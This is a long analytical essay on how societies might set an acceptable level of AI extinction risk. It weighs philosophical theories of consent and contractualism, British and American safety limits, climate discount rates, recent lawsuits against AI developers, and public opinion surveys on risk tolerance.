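For many risks that people never accepted, the law relies on compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths as Jeb does, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten of them to be injured. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit air travel if operators take due care and anyone who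 is hurt has a claim to compensation. After extinction nobody could make such a claim, so only the due care condition would remain, and Häggström argues that AI companies' present safety tests fall well short of it. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* goes further and proposes that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair, a limit that extinction would clearly exceed.

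Developers could pay people in advance, as employers do when they offer higher wages for dangerous work. Jones uses the value of a statistical life to price a 1% risk at $100,000 per person. At that price, developers would owe Americans about $34 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. Even if they could afford this, they would be paying some people for a risk those people had refused. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to offer Jeb only a payment scaled down to the one in a million chance of injury, because Jeb has lost an arm. Extinction would leave no one to compensate afterward, so a scaled-down payment in advance is the only kind developers could make.

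Hansson's own proposal is a fair exchange of risks and benefits. One driver may endanger another because the other may do the same in return, and both can get to work. More generally, Hansson would let others expose a person to a risk if society shares risks and benefits fairly and she gains from the arrangement as a whole. This suits extinction better than compensation does, since people can enjoy the benefits while they are alive. But each person has to benefit. If AI made its shareholders rich and left a farmer in Bolivia as poor as before, she would have no reason to accept any appreciable chance of dying for it, however much the world gained on average. The risks aren't reciprocal either, because a few companies endanger everyone and most people do nothing comparable in return. To meet Hansson's standard, a developer would have to show that the gains would be shared widely enough to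 make up for this imbalance.

Even then, the farmer might say no. Under Hansson's standard, the developer must be able to justify the risk to her but doesn't need her agreement.

### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known theory of what it means to justify an action to each person. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for someone in their own position, and nobody may add up different people's objections. So we may not kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs. An objection must be reasonable to count, so nobody can veto an action just by refusing to accept it.

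Contractualists disagree about whether applying this to risk means looking at each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or at the losses they expect to follow (*ex post*). Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* answer, uses an example that Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. Another would give each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

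Consider one of the children, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 and the second gives her

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

The second vaccine is better for Ann and, by the same calculation, for every other child. Frick concludes that we should use it, because we can tell each child that we did what was best for them given what we knew. Someone who takes the *ex post* view would reply that at least one child is practically certain to die, and about 1,000 are expected to. On this view, a child who dies has a stronger objection than one with a paralysed leg, so we should use the first vaccine. Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view but changed his mind, and credited an earlier version of Frick's paper.

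Rüger is not persuaded by Frick and offers counterexamples. In one, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is too thin to stop a bullet. You must choose between letting the villain shoot the hostage in the thin box, who will die, and letting him shoot at the other 25, who will survive with minor disfigurement and a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the thin box, contractualists will tell you to save that person. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed if the villain shoots at the thin box. That chance is worth about 9.6, slightly more than 9.5, so Frick's reasoning requires you to let the hostage in the thin box die. Rüger doesn't see why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent or opaque.

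Extinction differs from both examples because everyone survives or dies together. Suppose the second vaccine had a 0.1% chance of failing for all the children at once. Ann's prospects would still be worth 9.99, so Frick's answer wouldn't change. But the *ex post* answer would, because there would now be a 99.9% chance that nobody died. Curran (2025) explains in *Longtermism and aggregation* that *ex post* theorists discount an objection by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. The objection to the second vaccine then shrinks to a thousandth of its former strength, the same strength it had on the *ex ante* view, so the two views agree when a risk falls on everyone together.

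The *ex post* view may not protect people from an extinction gamble. It forbids a vaccine that will almost certainly kill about 1,000 of a million children, but may permit one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Endörfer describes a harm as foreseeable when the number of people multiplied by the risk to each comes to about one, or when someone is nearly certain to suffer it. These two descriptions roughly agree for separate accidents, but not for extinction. A 1% risk of extinction has an expected 80 million deaths, yet there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

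If AI also offered everyone the same benefits, contractualists of either kind could approve the gamble whenever it improved each person's prospects. In the case already mentioned from Jones's model, that means any risk up to 4.9%. Philosophers who refuse to add up gains and losses across people would then reach the same limit as an economist who treats the population as one typical consumer. Their limits would differ only because people differ in how much they would gain from AI and how much they have to lose.

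There are two reasons not to accept the result too quickly. All the children in Frick's example will die without a vaccine, but without advanced AI most people would go on living much as they do now. The calculation also leaves out what it is like to live under a threat. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. On that view, even if the gamble succeeded, people could object to the years they spent in danger.

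### What refusal would cost

Economists would answer that refusing AI also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.4% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. By this count, a year's delay would be worth it only if it reduced extinction risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. Assuming that deaths would halve immediately is very optimistic, but slower medical progress would still be a loss to people who are ill now, and nobody has asked them whether they consent to a delay.

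Contractualists may find this reply harder to resist than economists do. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. On average it would save 50 lives, but each person it protected would gain only a five in ten million chance of survival. Someone who refuses to add claims together, in order to protect individuals from the crowd, should save the patients. By the same reasoning, a single patient whom advanced AI would almost certainly cure has a stronger objection to stopping it than any healthy person has to a 1% risk, so that patient's need can outweigh a danger to everyone, however many healthy people there are.

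Some contractualists do allow claims to add up when each is strong enough to be compared with the opposing claim. They would have to decide whether a 1% chance of death is strong enough to count against certain death.

Supporters of consent can also reply that nobody caused the patient's disease, whereas the developer creates the extinction risk. A dying patient may agree to take a dangerous experimental drug, but that doesn't entitle her to give it to her neighbours. Driverless cars raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* sets out the argument that cities should allow them even if they are now less safe than human drivers, because perfected versions will save many more lives. Pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment would bear some of the extra danger. Most of them would survive to walk on safer streets, though, and a city could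 take the cars off the road if they proved too dangerous, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit and couldn't be reversed.

The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it can't settle every case. If advanced AI were certain to cure most diseases and carried a one in a billion risk of extinction, refusing it would be hard to defend to people who were dying. If the risk were 5%, those people would be asking a great deal of everyone else. Benefits that safer, narrower AI systems could provide also shouldn't count as losses from refusing the dangerous ones.

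### Authorisation by vote, and the lawsuit

Häggström gives up individual consent but thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understood the subject. He says we have none of this at present. He also thinks the public should have a say even if nobody dies, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

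A vote differs from a survey even when the same people give the same answers, because voters know that the result may bind them, while survey respondents say what they would accept knowing that nothing follows directly from their answers. A government that wins an election on a promise to permit a 1% risk has some authority to do so, which a pollster with the same result lacks. Someone who thinks the risk needs consent can therefore welcome surveys as evidence and still deny that they authorise anything.

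The tenth person may also be outvoted. Democracies bind minorities all the time, and governments have gone to war and kept nuclear weapons without asking each citizen. But constitutions protect some rights from any majority, and people who lose an election can usually campaign to reverse the decision at the next one, which they couldn't do if the gamble ended in extinction. One country's voters also can't authorise a risk for the rest of the world, so Häggström's remedy would at best give that country's public a veto.

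The wording of the question would also matter. In his column calling for a vote, Boykey Sidley admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper." Häggström's warning about repeated risks shows why voters would have to approve a total risk, not just a risk for each new model. If they approved a 2% risk per model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

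Without any such vote, some opponents have gone to court. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI say that the companies themselves put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. They quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which suggests that victims could go uncompensated even in a disaster far short of extinction.

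The nonprofits are suing to enforce a refusal, but they don't base their suit on a right to refuse. They claim under California's unfair competition law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems, and they also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny. The site had found no ruling as of the following day. In nuisance cases, California courts generally weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A judge who did that here would compare the risks of AI with its benefits, as the economists want someone to do.

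The nonprofits would also be refusing on behalf of many people who never asked them to, including some who want AI development to continue. An elected official has a better claim to act for the public. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, and in September the state asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it would not resume until it had further safeguards. The court had not yet ruled.

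## The case for a limit set by experts or by ethical argument

A regulator that can block AI models, or a judge weighing the dangers of AI against its benefits, needs a standard for how much risk is too much. Supporters of surveys and supporters of consent both base that standard on what members of the public say or refuse. Others think this is the wrong basis. Suppose the farmers of a valley know that they are draining an aquifer their grandchildren will need, and carry on because the crops pay well. They have the facts right and they all agree, but we can still ask whether they ought to do it. Similarly, if every adult alive would accept a 10% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing, their agreement would not show that the risk is acceptable. The public might also tolerate too little risk, for instance by refusing a technology that would save far more lives than it took.

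Some of those who reject public tolerance as the standard want regulators to set the limit with expert advice, as they already do for nuclear power and industrial safety. Others want to derive the limit from moral reasoning.

### British safety limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, first published its approach to judging risk in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended it to other industries. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for nothing more. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, but a company must keep them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly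 disproportionate to the extra safety. HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones, since society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk for some benefit even though not everyone would agree to bear it.

The top region begins at a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 for workers. For the public, who bear such risks because society as a whole benefits, it begins at one in 10,000. The bottom region begins at one in a million for both groups.

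HSE justifies its lowest figure, one in a million a year, by comparing it with other risks. It is tiny beside the background risk of dying, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime. It is also roughly the risk of death from electricity, which people accept and which saves many more lives than it takes. HSE gives less justification for the upper limits. The limit for workers reflects international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control, and HSE simply judged that the limit for the public should be ten times stricter. It also admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died in accidents at work, and about one in 21,000 in construction. A limit is easy to agree on when industry already meets it by such a margin. A limit on AI risk might require companies to give up something valuable, so the British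 experience is little guide to whether experts could get companies to comply with one.

The public influenced the British limits mainly through politics. HSE based its limit for accidents that kill many people at once on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining danger just tolerable.

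Public concern can also make HSE stricter than its numerical limits alone would make it. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some of those deaths happened because landlords had skipped simple safety checks, and public concern led HSE to take firm enforcement action. If experts think the controls on an activity are adequate but society, through its democratic institutions, does not, HSE will treat the risk as unacceptable and consider a ban. Such bans are very rare, but one keeps people under 18 out of certain jobs that could expose them to high levels of lead. The public therefore has something close to a veto over activities that pass the numerical test, but its approval does not normally save an activity that fails.

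The framework has lasted. In June 2025 HSE was preparing to republish it online and did not intend to change the principles. Tolerability of risk is also central to *Risk informed regulatory decision making*, a guide from ONR, the British nuclear regulator.

### American safety goals for reactors

In 1954 Congress told the nuclear regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but left it to work out what that meant. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes how the agency did this.

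The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety made the first formal proposal in 1980, using coal as a benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant that generated ten billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The committee proposed rejecting any reactor expected to cause more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity, and set a goal of fewer than two.

Other experts suggested different numbers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted to limit the most exposed neighbour's yearly risk of death to one in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of one in 10,000, which he considered equal to the risks people accept in daily life, and a design target of one in 100 million. Two experts at the reactor company General Atomic offered a choice of two policies for accidents with a yearly probability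 of one in 10,000 per reactor. One would allow such an accident to cause 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other only 0.1, a thousandfold difference that did not come from any disagreement about reactor physics.

The NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft in 1982, and revised it after receiving comments. It then evaluated the new version for two years before adopting its final policy in 1986. Under that policy, people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity.

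The NRC turned these principles into two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these limits were about one in two million and one in 500,000 a year.

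The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that so small an added risk would give a plant's neighbours no special reason for concern. This was partly a judgement about what ordinary people would mind, but the commissioners made it themselves, and the public could only comment on drafts. According to the NRC's history, setting such criteria is a "predominantly social and political task". The NRC's engineers had no special knowledge that 0.1% was right. But the NRC could compare dangers across industries, hear objections, and test and revise its numbers, none of which is possible with a survey alone.

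### Applying these limits to extinction

Extinction would kill everyone, so the yearly probability of extinction is part of each person's yearly risk of death. HSE's limit of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.1% over a decade. The AI in Jones's first growth model carries a risk of 1% a year, which is 100 times the limit, and the risk in his paper on safety spending is 1% over ten years, which is ten times the limit. HSE would therefore have to call both risks unacceptable.

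Even a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year seems high. In a world of eight billion people, it means an average of 800,000 deaths a year, and HSE recognises that a small risk to each individual can still be unacceptable in total.

Someone with high hopes for AI could object that regulators designed these limits for activities with much smaller benefits. A country that rejects an unsafe reactor can get its electricity in another way. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any existing industry has potential benefits comparable to AI's. They also note that the advice to ignore benefits when a risk is above the limit seems to be about applying a limit, and that benefits should always count when setting one. An AI limit copied from the chemical industry would therefore be based on a judgement about the benefits of chemicals.

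### Discount rates from behaviour and from ethics

The closest precedent for taking such a number from ethics comes from climate economics. The costs of cutting emissions fall mainly on people now, while much of the benefit arrives decades or centuries later. Economists therefore need a discount rate, which determines how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. The standard formula, which goes back to the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, is

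*r* = ρ + γ × *g*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person and γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's models. Their product reflects that an extra dollar is worth less to richer descendants. The other term, ρ, is the rate at which we discount people's wellbeing merely because it comes later.

In 1996 Kenneth Arrow and five co-authors, writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, distinguished two ways of choosing the discount rate. In the *descriptive* approach, economists infer it from observed behaviour, such as the returns people earn when they save and invest. In the *prescriptive* approach, they base it on an ethical judgement about how much weight later generations should receive.

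Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used the prescriptive approach. Stern held that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, so he set ρ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity would become extinct before the benefits arrived. With γ = 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In a 2007 review of Stern's work, William Nordhaus replied that such a rate was inconsistent with how people save and invest. He used a ρ of 1.5% and a γ of 2, which gives 5.5% when growth is 2%. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate, but less than $5,000 at Nordhaus's.

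In Nordhaus's climate model, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about $35 a ton with his numbers and about $360 with Stern's. When Nordhaus kept ρ near zero but raised γ to 3, so that the discount rate again matched market returns, the tax fell almost to $35. Treating generations equally therefore didn't by itself determine the tax. A high γ gives more weight to the fact that people today are probably poorer than their descendants will be, and so have less to spare.

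A survey of how much extinction risk people would accept belongs to the descriptive approach, but the best argument for that approach doesn't apply to extinction. If ordinary investments earn 5.5%, a society that puts its money into climate projects earning 1.4% leaves its descendants worse off than if it had chosen the ordinary investments and accepted some climate damage. Extinction would leave no descendants to receive the money, so people who want public preferences to set the limit on extinction risk need a different defence, such as the argument from democracy.

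Stern's approach doesn't transfer easily to AI policy either. His ρ of 0.1% a year implies a chance of extinction of nearly 10% in a century. Climate economists can treat that chance as given, but governments setting AI policy are trying to choose it. Giving the future more weight also doesn't always favour caution, as Jones's results for longer lives showed.

In *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, adds a survival term to the usual formula for social welfare. The term equals one while humanity exists and zero forever after extinction. A war or a recession reduces consumption for a time, but extinction removes everything that would have followed. Leigh calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of the people with a stake in preventing it are not yet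 born and cannot show through a market how much they value survival. He adds that a single voter gains almost nothing by studying the subject. Both are reasons to doubt that present behaviour could reveal the right limit.

Leigh also objects to discounting lives as economists discount money. He points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. His arithmetic is right, since 1.05 to the power of 500 is about 39 billion. But part of a 5% rate normally reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, which is no reason to count their lives for less. Without that part, at Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, one life in Columbus's time would count for about 1,700 today, which is far less extreme but still hard to defend.

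Leigh rejects the high rate because most people would not accept what it implies. He therefore uses the public's moral judgement to correct a figure that economists took from the public's financial behaviour. He also cites Jones's results on safety spending, so his case doesn't rest on ethics alone. Leigh proposes no numerical limit, but he wants governments to ask how a new technology would change the yearly risk of extinction, as they already ask about its effects on jobs and growth.

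### Who would set a limit for AI

AI companies already use *capability thresholds*, which specify what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed basing these on risk thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that releasing a model may add no more than 0.01% to the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. It would then trace how a model could help such a person and work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit. After that, it would mainly test for those capabilities, because they are much easier to measure than the risk. If the company sets the limit in advance, it can't wait for a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

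Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit, because companies profit from AI while other people bear much of the danger. They do not propose a limit, but they describe how regulators in other industries chose theirs. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities, and a few did a full cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied another regulator, which may be why one in a million turns up so often. Regulators agree less about accidents that kill many people at once. The yearly probability they accept for 1,000 deaths varies by a factor of up to 100,000.

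*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies still relied mostly on capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but often not how likely it is. Some companies would stop development or withhold the model if it crossed a threshold, while others would apply a set of stricter safeguards. Companies also often leave no margin for error in their estimates.

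Many companies also measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If they all do this, the total risk can keep rising even though no single release appears unacceptable. HSE and the NRC also judged risks against a baseline, but they used ordinary death rates, which don't rise when a competitor takes a bigger risk.

Ziosi and colleagues observe that the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic air accidents in the United States. They leave open who should do this for AI. They name developers, standards bodies, researchers in ethics and safety, and affected members of the public to help define acceptable risk, and regulators to later get companies to apply the criteria consistently. They also mention proposals to consult the public or panels of different interest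 groups. Koessler and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, but Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty and so many harms that are hard to quantify. Specialists in AI risk don't yet agree on who should set the limit or how.

### Expertise in facts and in values

Defenders of public preferences reply that experts have authority over facts but not over values. A recent dispute in nuclear regulation shows the difference. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal dose limits. The proposal followed an executive order that criticised the scientific model behind the rules, but Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC kept that model.

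The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the dose limits would stay the same and the agency was only removing "unnecessary ambiguity", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation just to save the industry money. Both sides could agree on what radiation does to the body and still disagree about how much a company should spend to reduce exposure. The NRC reopened that question after an order from the president, so leaving a limit to experts doesn't keep politics out of it.

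Moral reasoning has a similar problem, because somebody must decide whose ethics to use. Nordhaus complained that Stern had taken the position of a planner for the whole world. Views on extinction vary even more. In one of Jones's cases, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk, whereas someone who thinks it wrong to risk irreparable harm would accept almost none. Others would reach a different figure because they give more weight to people not yet born. Philosophers have no agreed way to settle such disputes, so a minister or an AI company that picked one theory would be imposing it on everyone who held another.

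Supporters of expert or ethical limits can answer that surveys also depend on someone's judgment. Whoever designs a survey must decide which benefits to describe, whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Letting those answers govern policy is itself an ethical decision, and respondents haven't made it. Others can at least examine and reject the premises of a moral argument, whereas a survey respondent can answer "2%" without giving a reason.

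Rival ethical theories also sometimes support the same policy. Stern and Nordhaus both wanted governments to put a price on carbon, although they disagreed about how high. Likewise, a 20% risk of extinction would be unacceptable under many theories if the only benefit were faster growth. Such agreement could justify a ceiling on the risk, but a regulator couldn't use it to choose between 1% and 0.01%.

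Experts also don't need to claim authority over values, because a legislature can give them the task and overrule their decision. Congress could have defined "adequate protection" itself, and ministers made the final judgement about Canvey Island. This arrangement gives the public some control without asking each person to name a probability, but only if the public knows what the experts have decided. HSE published its reasoning in draft, received more than 150 responses and then published its limits. The White House has not made public its framework for testing AI models.

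## What people say when asked how much risk they accept

Few surveys about AI measure how much risk people would accept. Most ask about beliefs or worries. For example, Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes.

University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians about explicit trade-offs in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). They compiled the technical report in November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026), and Noetel summarised the results for the public in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Half the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying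 advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about one in 30 million per flight.

### A 1% gamble and a ten-year delay

The gamble is a good one for someone who cares only about how long she lives. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years would have 60 if it succeeded and none if it killed her, so on average she would gain at any risk below one in three. At a 1% risk, she could expect 59.4 more years instead of 40, with climate change solved as well. Someone who refuses must care about more than her own lifespan, doubt that the benefits would arrive, or object to taking such a gamble at all.

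If half the sample refused at 1%, the median tolerance for this bargain is about 1%, provided the other half meant "yes" and not "I'm not sure". We can't tell how much risk the people who refused would accept, because someone who would take a one in 1,000 risk and someone who would take none would both have refused.

In the question about delay, respondents instead give up time in exchange for safety. The ten-year delay removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, or 0.45 points for each year of waiting. The earlier calculation assumed that advanced AI would immediately halve the world's deaths. On that assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 0.4 points of extinction risk, so the ten-year delay narrowly qualifies. A 50-year delay with the same total reduction would remove only 0.09 points a year, far below the threshold, yet most respondents supported delays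 of that length too. They may expect AI to save far fewer than 30 million lives a year. They may also have been thinking of their grandchildren, or have paid little attention to the difference between ten years and fifty.

What respondents understood by "catastrophic" matters a great deal here, but Noetel's article does not define the word. The same team's earlier work doesn't settle the matter. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that in the 2024 round of the survey, about one in three Australians thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. But *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024), which describes that round for a general audience, uses the phrase "catastrophic risks".

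The expert forecasts in Noetel's article, 2% to 12% by 2100, seem to be about a catastrophe short of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the article's figures match its forecasts for catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and AI experts gave it 12%. For extinction, the two groups gave 0.38% and 3%.

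These figures also reproduce the "4,000 times" in Noetel's title. If extinction kills everyone and a lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of people, the superforecasters' estimates imply an average of about 590,000 deaths a year until 2100, roughly 4,000 times the 150 or so deaths a year from commercial aviation. The AI experts' estimates imply about 28,000 times as many deaths as aviation, close to the 30,000 in the article.

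Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds what the public will tolerate. That is right by the airline standard, but by the standard of the 1% gamble it depends on whether "risk" means catastrophe or extinction. A 2% risk of catastrophe is twice the 1% risk that half the sample refused, but a 0.38% risk of extinction is well below it.

### Airline safety against a 1% risk

The airline standard and the 1% gamble differ by a factor of 300,000. In the sample, 94% wanted AI to be as safe as flying, and 50% did not refuse the gamble. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers, so the difference is unlikely to be simply a matter of cautious people giving one answer and bold people the other.

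The two figures differ partly because they measure different kinds of risk. The airline figure is an *individual risk*, one person's chance of being killed by an activity, and it covers a single flight. The gamble involves a *societal risk*, the chance that an activity kills many people at once, and society takes it once. Comparing them requires deciding how many flights AI is equivalent to. A person who took 100 flights a year for 75 years would run a total risk of 7,500 in 30 million, or 0.025%. Alternatively, AI might count as equally safe if it killed no more people in an average year than airlines do. With eight billion people alive, 150 expected deaths a year correspond to an extinction risk of one in 53 million a year, or about one in 700,000 over 75 years.

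"As safe as flying" could mean a lifetime limit of one in 4,000 or one in 700,000, and the respondents chose neither. They probably had no number in mind, since people know that flying is safe but few know that the risk is one in 30 million.

Even the most lenient of these conversions leaves a fortyfold gap, and differences in what respondents had to consider can explain it. The airline question offered nothing in return for accepting more danger, whereas the gamble offered an end to climate change and two decades of life. A person can consistently want a perfectly safe toaster and agree to dangerous surgery. Respondents may also have taken "AI systems" to mean chatbots or driverless cars, which people expect manufacturers to make safe before selling them.

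The form of a question can affect people's answers about risk, even when the question is factual. In 1983 Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly well-known diseases such as influenza were. Some estimated the number of deaths per 100,000 people who caught the disease, and others estimated how many people survived for each one who died. After conversion to the same units, the estimates for a single disease sometimes differed by a factor of more than 50.

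A regulator could therefore cite SARA to support a limit of either 1% or one in 30 million, depending on which survey question it used. The choice of question matters far more than sampling error, which is only about three percentage points for a result of 50% with 933 respondents.

### Safety or innovation

Other surveys leave out probabilities and ask people to choose between goals. The most elaborate is a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. The researchers infer how much each feature matters to respondents by comparing how often they choose packages with and without it.

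In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents made three choices about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare, and read a short account of the benefits and risks before each set.

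Proposals for safety won roughly 56% of the time and proposals for innovation roughly 44%, whereas each would have won half the time if the goal had made no difference. The gap of 12 percentage points was about four times the effect of who would write the rules or where they would apply. It slightly understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same goal and one of them had to lose. When the goals differed, safety must have won about 60% of the time.

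The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. The result in India gives some support to Charles Jones's suggestion that poorer countries might accept more risk, though the pattern across countries is inconsistent. The survey better supports his worry that entrepreneurs are more willing to take risks than the average person, because respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. The people who run AI companies come from that group, though few of the respondents in it can have been AI developers.

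This design avoids some problems of a direct question. Respondents can't simply endorse everything, and the order of the features varies from person to person. Lundgren and Tallberg also checked for inattention by including a seemingly ordinary question about news sources, in which they instructed respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Their results held among those who followed the instruction.

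But the experiment doesn't establish how much risk people would accept. A person who prefers a safety rule for AI in the workplace has said nothing about extinction, or about how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety. A conjoint experiment could measure these preferences if its packages contained numbers. Researchers could vary the extinction risk from, say, 0.01% to 5%, along with income growth and extra years of life, and then estimate how many extra years people would want in exchange for each additional percentage point of risk.

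Americans gave similar answers to cruder poll questions in the autumn of 2026. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, 48% said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so at least 15% of the sample saw such a risk but didn't support a pause. Some of them may have been undecided, but others presumably thought the benefits were worth the risk. The poll has no closer measure of tolerance than this.

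Two days after that poll came out, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. The two results don't conflict, because the *Politico* poll offered a pause or continued development, and people who wanted something in between had to choose one of them.

Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) shows how much a middle option can affect survey answers. Australians preferred a balanced approach that keeps people safe and enables innovation when it was offered. When the researchers removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. A campaign can quote whichever result suits it, and Minderoo was campaigning for safer AI at the time.

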